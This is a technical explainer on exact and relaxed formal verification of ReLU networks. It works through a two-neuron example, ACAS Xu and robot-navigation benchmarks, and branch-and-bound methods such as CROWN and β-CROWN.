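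For the two-neuron network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, and the objective is to maximise h1 + h2. The solver first lets a1 and a2 take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The maximum of this program is 3, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The network's real output at that input is 2, so 3 is only an upper limit. The solver then fixes the binary variables one at a time:

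| Fixed so far | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3 |
| a1 = 0 | 2 |
| a1 = 1 | 3 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 2 |
| a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 2 |

With a1 = 0, the linear program has its maximum of 2 at the input (1, −1), where the network's actual output is also 2. No other case can exceed 2, so this is the network's exact maximum, and the solver found it by solving five linear programs.

If we had known only that both pre-activations lie between −10 and 10, the constraints would still be correct, but the first upper limit would be 11 instead of 3, and the limit for a1 = 0 would be 6 instead of 2. The solver could then no longer close that case early, so it would have to split it too and solve two more linear programs. In a network with hundreds of neurons, every case that stays open can double the work below it.

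Tight bounds also reduce the number of binary variables. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. Neither case needs the binary variable a. When x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.4 and 0.4, both pre-activations lie between 0.1 and 1.4, so both neurons are always on and a single linear program finds the maximum of y.

In a deep network, simple interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it ignores that neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs. Verifiers therefore do a lot of computation to tighten l and u before they start splitting. Marabou can solve a separate linear program, or even a small MILP, to tighten a neuron's bounds. Loose bounds may also partly explain why Gurobi timed out in 2017 on every query that needed case splits. Marabou 2.0 has an optional mode that tightens the bounds and then gives the entire MILP to Gurobi.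 Wu and colleagues included it because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can have complementary strengths.

### Exact set propagation

A third approach computes the network's entire output set by passing the set of inputs through the network layer by layer and splitting it wherever an unstable neuron switches between active and inactive.

A star set is a convenient way to store each piece. It consists of a centre c, direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a list of linear inequalities. It contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients α satisfy the inequalities. Applying a layer's weights and biases changes only the centre and the directions. To split at a neuron with input z, the verifier makes two copies of the star, adding z ≥ 0 to the first and z ≤ 0 to the second. In the second copy, it also sets the neuron's coordinate to zero. It then uses a linear program to check whether each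 copy is empty, and discards any that are.

In the two-neuron network, the first layer's weights turn the square of inputs into a diamond in the (z1, z2) plane, with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Splitting at z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 cuts the diamond into four triangles. The triangle where both neurons are on is unchanged. Where only one neuron is on, the other coordinate becomes zero, so the triangle flattens into a segment from 0 to 2 along one axis. Where both are off, the triangle collapses to the point (0, 0). Adding the two coordinates gives the range [0, 2] for the triangle and for each segment, and 0 for the point. The union of these ranges is [0, 2], so the maximum is again 2.

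The coefficients of a star still refer to the original inputs, so the method can also recover every input that violates a property. If the limit on y is 1.5, adding the constraint y > 1.5 to each piece gives the violating inputs, which cover about 14% of the square. Kaulen and colleagues list this as a feature of NNV, a verifier based on star sets.

Other exact methods store the pieces as polytopes. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes one that computes the full output set before comparing it with the unsafe region, so the same set can be used to check another property over the same inputs. The drawback of all these methods is that the verifier has to process every piece, even those nowhere near the unsafe region.

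### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a decision table by solving a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of problem reinforcement learning addresses. The table took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. The networks are therefore policies, though researchers did not train them directly with reinforcement learning.

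Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network.

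Katz and colleagues checked ten properties with Reluplex:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
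| 3 and 4: if the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never clear of conflict | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5 to 10: consistent advice in a specific region | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 timeout | 100 hours |

The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation of property 8 was a real error. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

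Reluplex's proofs needed far fewer cases than there are possible activation patterns. For property 1, the search reached an average depth of 47 nested splits. A full tree of that depth has more than 10¹⁴ branches, but Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits per network.

Later tools are much faster. *NNV* (2020) reports 1,371 seconds for property 3 and 470 seconds for property 4 with exact star sets on four processor cores, compared with 28,156 and 12,475 seconds for Reluplex. NNV also covered all 45 networks and found that the three outside the original study violate both properties. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that another star-set tool, nnenum, verifies all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a standard laptop, while the completed Reluplex runs took about ten days. Differences in hardware, and possibly in the benchmarks, cannot account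 for a factor of more than a thousand.

Most of the gain seems to come from avoiding exact analysis. nnenum tries fast over-approximations first and uses more exact analysis only when they fail. Pure enumeration still has trouble with the ACAS Xu networks. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), an exact star-set analysis of property 2 timed out on three of them. ACAS Xu remains part of VNN-COMP, whose rules limit the combined timeouts for a benchmark to six hours.

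### Robot navigation policies

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied exact verification to policies trained by reinforcement learning to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. Each policy has nine inputs (seven laser distance readings plus the angle and distance to the target) and two layers of 16 ReLUs, and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. Amir and colleagues trained 260 policies with each of DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96% of attempts during training.

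They used Marabou to check six properties of each of the 780 policies. Three concern collisions in which the robot could have turned away but drives into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The other three concern endless turning on the spot, either alternating between left and right or going round in full circles.

A circle takes twelve turns of 30°, so the query contains twelve copies of the network, each of which receives the sensor readings that result from the previous turn. These readings would normally be hard to predict without a map, but the laser beams are also 30° apart, so after one turn, six of the seven readings move over by one position and only one is new.

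Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, including every DDQN policy. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, satisfied all six properties. Amir and colleagues reproduced some of the failures on a physical robot. They also searched for collisions with a gradient-based attack, which follows the slope of the network towards a violation and is much better than random testing. The attack found 1,421 violations, while Marabou found 2,126, so the attack alone would have missed a third of the violated properties.

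Running time grew quickly as queries covered more decisions. Queries about one decision (32 ReLUs) usually took seconds, and those about two (64 ReLUs) took minutes. Queries about twelve decisions (384 ReLUs) usually took hours, and nearly three in ten reached the 12-hour limit.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

A policy can succeed in 96% of attempts and still fail the check, perhaps because its unsafe inputs are very rare. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore measured what fraction of the input region is unsafe. For the two-neuron network with a limit of 1.5, this fraction is 14%, as found above.

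The tool ProVe divides the input region into boxes and bounds the network's output on each one. If the bounds show that a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, ProVe stops splitting it. Otherwise it splits the box again, until the boxes reach a chosen minimum size. Boxes that contain both safe and unsafe inputs can't be classified as either, so the answer is exact only up to that size. The method also needs much more computation as the number of inputs grows. For a navigation policy with nine inputs, halving a box along every input produces 512 smaller boxes.

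Corsi and colleagues trained thousands of agents on a grid game and on robot navigation. They found that unsafe inputs can cluster in small regions that an ordinary evaluation would probably miss, and that these regions move unpredictably during training. A policy that passes a check at one point in training may therefore fail it later.

Counting unsafe inputs is harder than finding one. Corsi and colleagues cite a proof that it is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari and colleagues list five methods that enumerate unsafe inputs, and only one, published by Matoba and Fleuret in 2020, is both sound and complete. Even bounding the unsafe fraction can be difficult for small networks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), a baseline that used branch and bound to compute the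 probability of an unsafe output timed out on every ACAS Xu benchmark tested.

### Where exact methods stop being usable

The limit depends partly on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues checked whether one ACAS Xu network gives the same advice everywhere within a distance δ of a chosen input. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at δ = 0.1. The network had 300 ReLUs both times, but a larger region leaves more of them unstable.

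This is why exact tools are sometimes useful on very large networks. The nnenum team entered its tool for a VNN-COMP benchmark that uses an image network with 138 million parameters, where some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change. For the wide input regions that matter in control, the practical limit in the experiments above was a few hundred ReLUs. Networks with 32 ReLUs were easy to analyze, those with 300 took anywhere from minutes to a timeout depending on the property and the tool, and at 384 a substantial share of the navigation queries did not finish.

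Exact solving is now mostly one component of a larger verifier. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2025, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. For networks with millions of parameters, it relies on fast linear bounds and splits cases on GPUs. NNV uses approximate star sets first and runs its exact analysis last, where possible.

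## What does replacing an activation by linear bounds gain and lose?

Most current verifiers first try fast bounds, which they compute by replacing each activation with linear bounds. This replacement, called a relaxation, makes the problem convex, so the verifier can bound the output of a large network quickly. But the result is an over-approximation, which may be too loose to prove a true property. How much precision a relaxation loses depends mainly on how much information it keeps about how the neurons' values are related.

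### Intervals

The simplest relaxation stores a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Interval bound propagation passes these bounds through the network with ordinary arithmetic, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. In the two-neuron network, both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4.

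The real maximum is 2. The first neuron outputs 2 only at the input (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1). The interval calculation does not account for the shared inputs, so it adds two maxima that never occur together. This error also occurs without an activation. The sum z1 + z2 equals 2x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but adding the two intervals gives −4 to 4.

### The triangle

A better relaxation comes from letting the on/off variable a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value from 0 to 1. For an unstable neuron with bounds l < 0 < u, the encoding's two upper limits on h are h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). Multiplying the first by −l and the second by u, both positive numbers, and adding the results makes every term with a cancel:

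(u − l)·h ≤ u(z − l)

Together with the encoding's two lower limits, this gives three linear constraints on each unstable neuron:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any h and z that satisfy these three inequalities also satisfy the encoding's constraints with a = h/u, so the two descriptions are equivalent. On a graph of h against z, the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The upper side joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. It is least accurate at z = 0, where the ReLU's output is 0 but the line allows values up to −ul/(u − l).

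With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, which equals x1 + 2, so y is at most 3. This is tighter than the interval bound because x2 cancels, but it is still too loose to prove the limit of 2.5.

Everett points out that relaxations become looser as the input set grows. If x1 lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both neurons are always on and the triangle method gives the exact maximum, 1.5, while intervals give 2. If the ranges widen to between 0 and 1 for x1 and between −0.5 and 0.5 for x2, the neurons are unstable. The true maximum is then 2, but the triangle method gives 2.25 and intervals give 3.

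### Zonotopes

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow in a large network. A zonotope avoids these programs by describing each neuron as a constant plus multiples of error terms, each between −1 and 1. It is like a star set whose coefficients vary independently. Neurons that depend on the same input share its error term, so dependencies can cancel as they do with the triangle.

An unstable ReLU adds one new error term. The verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), one through the origin and one along the top of the triangle. In the two-neuron network these lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so

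- h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e1/2
- h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + e2/2

where e1 and e2 are the new terms. Their sum is y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound matches the triangle's. The lower bound is worse than the one from intervals, because a line with positive slope through the origin allows the ReLU a negative output.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify as early verifiers that bound an activation between parallel lines. CROWN and DeepPoly allow the lower line to have a different slope and obtain tighter results.

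### Bound propagation

Different groups developed CROWN and DeepPoly, but the two methods are mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. For each unstable neuron, both methods keep the triangle's upper line and a single lower line, h ≥ αz. Any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid because the line then never rises above the ReLU. With only one line on each side, the verifier can use substitution instead of linear programming.

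The substitution starts at the output and works backwards. To bound y from above in the two-neuron network, the verifier

1. writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, y = h1 + h2;
2. replaces each h with its upper line, y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1);
3. replaces each pre-activation with its formula, y ≤ x1 + 2;
4. takes the largest value over the input square, which is 3.

In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for every layer. If a neuron has a negative coefficient, an upper bound on the output must use that neuron's lower line. For example, h1 − h2 is at most z1/2 + 1 − αz2. With α = 0 this is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum. One reason to work backwards is that the sign of a neuron's coefficient, which determines the line to use, depends on the later layers. A forward calculation would have to fix the line before processing those layers.

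*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the backward pass that computes gradients during training, and reports a similar running time. But a deep network needs more than one pass, because the lines for each neuron depend on its l and u, and the tightest way to get these by substitution is to treat that neuron as an output and run a backward pass from it. Passes from later layers are longer, so the total time grows quadratically with the number of layers, according to Salman and colleagues.

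Errors in these intermediate bounds build up. Suppose the two-neuron network had another neuron, ReLU(y − 2.5). Its pre-activation never exceeds −0.5, so the neuron is always off. But with the bound y ≤ 3, the verifier must allow pre-activations up to 0.5 and relax the neuron as if it were unstable, which adds error to every later layer.

### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line is the best possible, but the best lower slope depends on the input region. On the full square, setting α = 0 for both neurons gives the exact lower bound of 0 on y, while α = 1 gives only y ≥ 2x1 ≥ −2. If x1 ranges from 0.5 to 1 instead, α = 1 gives the exact minimum of 1, and α = 0 still gives 0. CROWN and DeepPoly use l and u to choose each neuron's slope, usually 0 or 1.

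Sometimes neither of these values is good. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x + 1) + ½

The second neuron is always active, so the output equals |x|/2 and its minimum is 0. Replacing the first ReLU with αx gives the lower bound (α − ½)x, whose minimum is −|α − ½|. This is −½ when α is 0 or 1, and equals the exact minimum of 0 when α is ½.

Because the bound depends on α through a formula, a computer can improve α by gradient ascent. Every slope it tries gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. α-CROWN is the version of CROWN that optimizes α this way. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that α-CROWN gives bounds competitive with those from linear programs and still runs efficiently on GPUs.

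Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose feasible solutions bound the optimum of the first. Salman and colleagues explain that a backward pass quickly finds a feasible solution to the dual of the triangle's program. So if l and u stay fixed, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program. Tuning α cannot improve the upper bound of 2.5 either, because both neurons have positive coefficients in y and the bound therefore uses only the upper lines, which do not contain α.

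### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u (its convex hull), so no convex constraint on z and h alone can be tighter. This limit is called the single-neuron barrier, or convex relaxation barrier.

The two-neuron network illustrates the source of the remaining error. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1, and the triangle allows both neurons to output 1.5. The point (z, h) = (1, 1.5) lies three quarters of the way from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). For the first neuron, these end points correspond to the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so an output of 1.5 is an average over those inputs with weights ¼ and ¾. For the second neuron, the average is over (−1, 1) and (1, −1) with the same weights. Each average is valid for its own neuron, but no single average over inputs gives both outputs.

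Salman and colleagues proved that the barrier applies to a large family of seemingly different verifiers, including several derived from dual problems. They then measured its effect on image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For every hidden neuron, they solved linear programs to get the tightest l and u, then solved the final program exactly, which gives the best result possible within the family. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

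One test estimated the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. A gradient-based attack gave an upper bound on that change, and a verifier gave a lower bound. On ten MNIST images, for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound, even when the verifier used the best possible relaxation.

A second test measured robust error, the share of test images that some permitted change could cause the network to misclassify. The network was normally trained, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 0.02. Mixed-integer programming showed that the true robust error was between 10.2% and 13.5%. A fast bound-propagation method could only guarantee that it was at most 35.1%, and the best relaxation lowered this bound to 26.4%. That removed more than a third of the excess, but the bound was still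 about twice the true error or more. Salman and colleagues considered such improvements too small to close the gap. These 2019 experiments did not include control policies, so they do not show how large the gap is for a typical controller.

### Relaxing several quantities together

One way past the barrier is to relate a ReLU's output to the neuron's separate inputs, not only to their weighted sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) develops such a relaxation, which still handles one neuron at a time. In the two-neuron network, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation method built on the relaxation's inequalities outperformed the strongest possible algorithm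 subject to the barrier.

Another way is to relax several neurons jointly. For the two-neuron network, the joint convex hull adds the inequality

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2

The right-hand side is 1 + x1, so y is again at most 2. The gain depends on knowing which pairs of pre-activations can occur. In this network they form the diamond from the previous section, where z1 + z2 never exceeds 2. If the verifier had only the bounds −2 and 2 for each pre-activation, it would have to allow z1 = z2 = 2. The inequality fails at that point, since h1 + h2 would be 4 and the right-hand side only 3, so the joint relaxation would be no better than two separate triangles.

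The first method of this kind was k-ReLU, which relaxes groups of at most k unstable neurons. A later method, PRIMA, scales better because it approximates the groups' convex hulls. Large groups take a lot of computation because they can have many activation patterns, and the number of possible groups also grows quickly. A layer with 50 unstable neurons contains 1,225 pairs.

Grouping only the unstable neurons can miss useful information, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. A network can compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). This network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group and gives an upper bound of 1.5, the same as the triangle relaxation. If the relaxation also includes the stable neuron that carries x2, it can add the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2)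 ≤ 1 − x2, and the bound becomes exactly 1.

Semidefinite relaxations connect neurons differently, through products of their values. A ReLU output h with input z satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, and the last equation forces h to be either 0 or z. Because this equation contains products of unknowns, the verifier introduces a new variable for each product and arranges these variables in a matrix. Actual neuron values would produce a matrix of a very restricted form, but the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which ensures that the value it gives for the square of any linear combination of the unknowns is never negative.

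The two-neuron network shows what the product equations add. Let d = h1 − h2. Adding the equations h² = hz for both neurons gives

(y² + d²)/2 = x1·y + x2·d

Since both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most y + |d|. Rearranging gives (y − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2, so y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is also the optimum of the semidefinite program with the input limits written as x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1. The bound is not exact, but it proves the limit of 2.5.

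Semidefinite programs take much more computation to solve than linear ones, and their bounds are not always tighter. Salman and colleagues observe that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron, while the semidefinite relaxation can be tighter when neurons interact. In 2019 they also saw no clear way to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLU.

### Could a different network avoid the loss?

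Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact for one and loose for another. Baader and colleagues therefore asked which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box of inputs.

With one input, tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions. Intervals can be exact for every increasing or decreasing piecewise linear function, but not for |x|. When |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 on the range from −1 to 1, where the true maximum is 1. An earlier proof shows that no other network for |x| is exact on every interval. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex piecewise linear function, including |x|.

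Baader and colleagues build a convex piecewise linear function from one ReLU for each point where the slope changes, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for every combination of directions, so ten such points give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 suitable networks, whereas DeepPoly with α = 0 is exact for only one network of a closely related form. A joint relaxation of a whole layer can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input.

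With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum function. Baader and colleagues prove this using a very small region around a point where x1 = x2. Because a finite network has finitely many linear regions, the point and the region can be chosen so that every ReLU there is either stable or switches exactly on the line x1 = x2. Within that region, a linear function plus a single ReLU of x1 − x2 can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle bounds. To compute the maximum, this simplified network must be x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). After the region is rescaled to the unit square, the simplified network's triangle upper bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1, so the original network's bound is not exact either.

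This failure occurs even though the maximum function is easy to bound. It increases with both inputs, so its value at one corner of a box is its exact upper bound. The theorem rules out only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error ε, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within ε of the function's true bounds. Even the loosest relaxation in this section can therefore be nearly exact in principle, but the network required may be far larger than the one someone wants to verify, and the result does not say how to train it.

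Mao and colleagues extend the negative results to joint relaxations. They consider the strongest possible layerwise relaxation, which computes the convex hull for all the neurons in a layer together. In their example, the first layer has two outputs, u1 and u2, and can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. This sum is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce, but 0 at the midpoint. The convex hull contains the midpoint, and later layers cannot remove it, so the verifier's lower bound is at most 0.

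Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues build a network in which extra layers that copy their inputs separate the two important parts, so no block of that size contains both. The relaxation is always exact only if it covers the whole network at once, and computing that convex hull is no easier than the original problem. Their result also covers sigmoid and tanh networks, and they formalised all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

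Joint relaxations still have an advantage in theory. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which the strongest layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. This is not true of the triangle relaxation, which cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum function. The equivalent network clips the original output to its exact range, so building it requires already knowing that range. The proof therefore does not give a practical way to find such a network.

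### Is a tighter relaxation always better?

For a given network, input region and set of intermediate bounds, a relaxation that fits inside another can never give a worse answer. But many relaxations do not fit inside one another, and they take different amounts of time. The results for the two-neuron network show both differences:

| Relaxation | Bounds on y | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | one forward pass |
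| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | one forward pass |
| Bound propagation, α = 0 | 0 to 3 | backward passes |
| Triangle | 0 to 3 | linear programs |
| Semidefinite | 0 to 2.41 | semidefinite program |
| ReLU joined to its separate inputs | 0 to 2 | linear programs or propagation |
| Both neurons joined | 0 to 2 | convex hull, then linear programs |
| Exact | 0 to 2 | |

A zonotope encloses each ReLU more tightly than an interval does, but it gives a looser lower bound on the output y. Which is better depends on whether the property limits the output from above or below.

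A verifier can use the time saved by a faster, looser method to split the input into smaller regions. Triangle bounds prove the limit of 2.5 when the input square is cut into four equal squares, while interval bounds need a grid of 16. The interval method therefore finishes first if each of its calculations takes less than a quarter of the time of a triangle calculation. Li and colleagues report that, on real networks, a GPU can run bound propagation on tens of thousands of input regions simultaneously. A linear program's slightly better bound on one region has to be weighed against the number of regions that bound propagation could process in the same time.

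The best choice of relaxation also depends on the network's training. Salman and colleagues included networks trained to do well under a fast bound-propagation relaxation. For one of these networks, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the true robust error was 14.5%. The fast method proved an upper bound of 18.3%, and the best relaxation lowered it only to 17.2%. Training had already removed most of the looseness, so solving the linear programs exactly gained about one percentage point, compared with nearly nine on the normally trained network above.

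A tighter relaxation can even make training worse. Baader and colleagues report that training with intervals consistently gave better results than training with tighter relaxations, and that all the leading methods in 2023 relied on intervals. To explain this, they cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective harder to optimise because it can jump suddenly or be too sensitive to changes in the weights. However, training with intervals tends to produce networks that are easy to bound but noticeably less accurate on ordinary inputs.

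## How does splitting into cases recover the lost precision?

A verifier can recover precision by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one separately, because a relaxation tightens as the input region shrinks and is exact for stable neurons. This method is called branch and bound, and the leading verifiers combine it with fast linear bounds.

### The algorithm

The verifier starts with a single case, the whole input region, and repeats three steps:

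1. Compute a bound on the output over the case. If the bound proves the property there, close the case.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, for instance by running the network at the input where the bound is worst. If the network violates the property, stop and report that input.
3. Otherwise, split the case in two and return to step 1 with each part. A split either halves the range of one input or takes an unstable neuron and treats "on" and "off" separately.

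When no unproven case remains, the property holds over the whole region. A mixed-integer solver follows much the same steps but solves a linear program to compute each bound.

Splitting on neurons makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Each split fixes one neuron, so if n neurons are unstable, the network becomes linear within a case after at most n splits. A linear program then either proves the property for that case or finds a violating input. In the worst case, the method must still solve 2ⁿ linear programs, and parallel hardware doesn't change this much. A GPU that bounds 10,000 cases at once gains about 13 levels of splitting, because 2¹³ is 8,192.

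### Finishing the two-neuron example

Bound propagation gave an upper bound of 3 for the two-neuron network, which was too loose to prove the motor limit of 2.5. Splitting on h1 and then on h2 gives the same upper limits as the mixed-integer solver, this time by substitution alone:

| Case | Linear upper bound on y | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| no split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| h1 off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
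| h1 on | (3x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | 3 |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2x1 | 2 |

The "h1 off" case closes immediately. The bound for the "h1 on" case stays at 3 because of the input (1, 1), where h1 now has its exact value of 2 but the relaxation still allows h2 to be 1 instead of 0. Splitting this case on h2 removes that error. The proof then consists of three closed cases, each with a bound of 2.

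Closing "h1 off" early saves only one case in this network, but early closing saves far more in larger networks. In a network with n unstable neurons, a case that closes after k splits covers up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ patterns.

### Using the split conditions in the bound

The bounds in the table hold over the whole square, so the proof never needed the condition z1 ≥ 0 that defines the "h1 on" case. Often the condition is essential. The previous section used the network

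ReLU(x) − ½·ReLU(x + 1) + ½

with x between −1 and 1, where the output equals |x|/2. Suppose the property is that the output never falls below −0.1. With a lower slope of 0 or 1 for the first neuron, the lower bound is −½, so the verifier splits on that neuron. The output is x/2 in the "on" case and −x/2 in the "off" case. If the verifier still minimises over the whole interval, it gets −½ both times. The split has gained nothing, and there is no unstable neuron left to split. (A slope of ½ would have proved this property without a split, but larger networks have the same problem with no such easy way out.)

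The verifier has not used the fact that x ≥ 0 in the "on" case and x ≤ 0 in the "off" case. In this example, it could do so by shortening the interval for x. In general, though, a condition such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 cuts diagonally through the box of inputs and leaves a region that is not a box, while the last step of bound propagation minimises a linear function over a box.

β-CROWN, which Akinwande and colleagues describe as the remedy for this problem, moves the condition into the function. In the "on" case it subtracts βz from the function to be minimised, where β is zero or positive. Since z ≥ 0 for every input in the case, the subtraction can only lower the function there, so a lower bound on the new function is also a lower bound on the old one. In the example, the new function is

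x/2 − βx = (½ − β)x

and its minimum over the whole interval is −|½ − β|. With β = ½ the bound is 0, which proves the property. In the "off" case, where z ≤ 0, the verifier adds βz instead and again gets 0.

Each split neuron has its own multiplier β, which the backward pass adds to the coefficient of that neuron's pre-activation. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so gradient ascent can tune them together with the slopes α. If no input satisfies all the conditions of a case, suitable multipliers can raise the bound without limit, which verifies the case. Once every neuron is fixed, the best multipliers give the same bound as the linear program. Gradient ascent may only approach that bound, so a verifier may still need a linear programming solver when the margin is very small.

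### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of the splits does not affect the correctness of the answer, but it can greatly affect the running time. If a verifier first split on ten neurons that hardly influence the output, it would have 1,024 copies of the original problem. Each copy would take three cases to close, so the proof for the two-neuron network would grow from three cases to 3,072.

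Trying every possible split would be too slow in a network with thousands of unstable neurons. BaBSR, a rule that Rudy Bunel and colleagues published in 2020, estimates the benefit of every split from a single backward pass. The main term is the neuron's coefficient in the bound multiplied by −ul/(u − l), the height of the triangle at z = 0, and it applies only to neurons where the bound uses the upper line. Another term accounts for the neuron's bias.

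In the two-neuron network, both triangles have height 1 and both coefficients are 1, so the neurons tie. The extra neuron from the first section, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99) with weight 100, has pre-activations between −3.99 and 0.01. Its triangle is only about 0.01 high, but multiplying by the weight of 100 makes this part of its score about 1 as well. A rule based on height alone would rank this neuron last, although it is the one that makes the property false.

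BaBSR's scores don't account for how a split tightens the bounds of later neurons. A successor, filtered smart branching, uses these scores only to make a shortlist, then computes quick bounds for both parts of each shortlisted split and picks the most promising. Because it looks only one step ahead, it can still undervalue a useful split. In the two-neuron network, splitting either neuron alone leaves one case with a bound of 3, so neither split seems to improve the worst case, even though two splits complete the proof.

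### Cutting planes and clipping

A closed case can also help with the cases that are still open. Let a be 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off, as in the mixed-integer encoding. Suppose the verifier has closed the case where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. Any counterexample must then break at least one of these three conditions, so

a1 + a2 + (1 − a3) ≤ 2

An inequality like this is a cutting plane, and it excludes one eighth of all activation patterns. If the case closes without the condition on neuron 3, the verifier can use the stronger inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 1, which excludes a quarter.

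For the two-neuron network, y is at most 2 when h1 is off, which proves the limit for that case without further splitting. By symmetry, the same holds when h2 is off. The limit can therefore be violated only if both neurons are on (a1 = 1 and a2 = 1). In that case y is 2x1, which is also at most 2, so the proof is complete.

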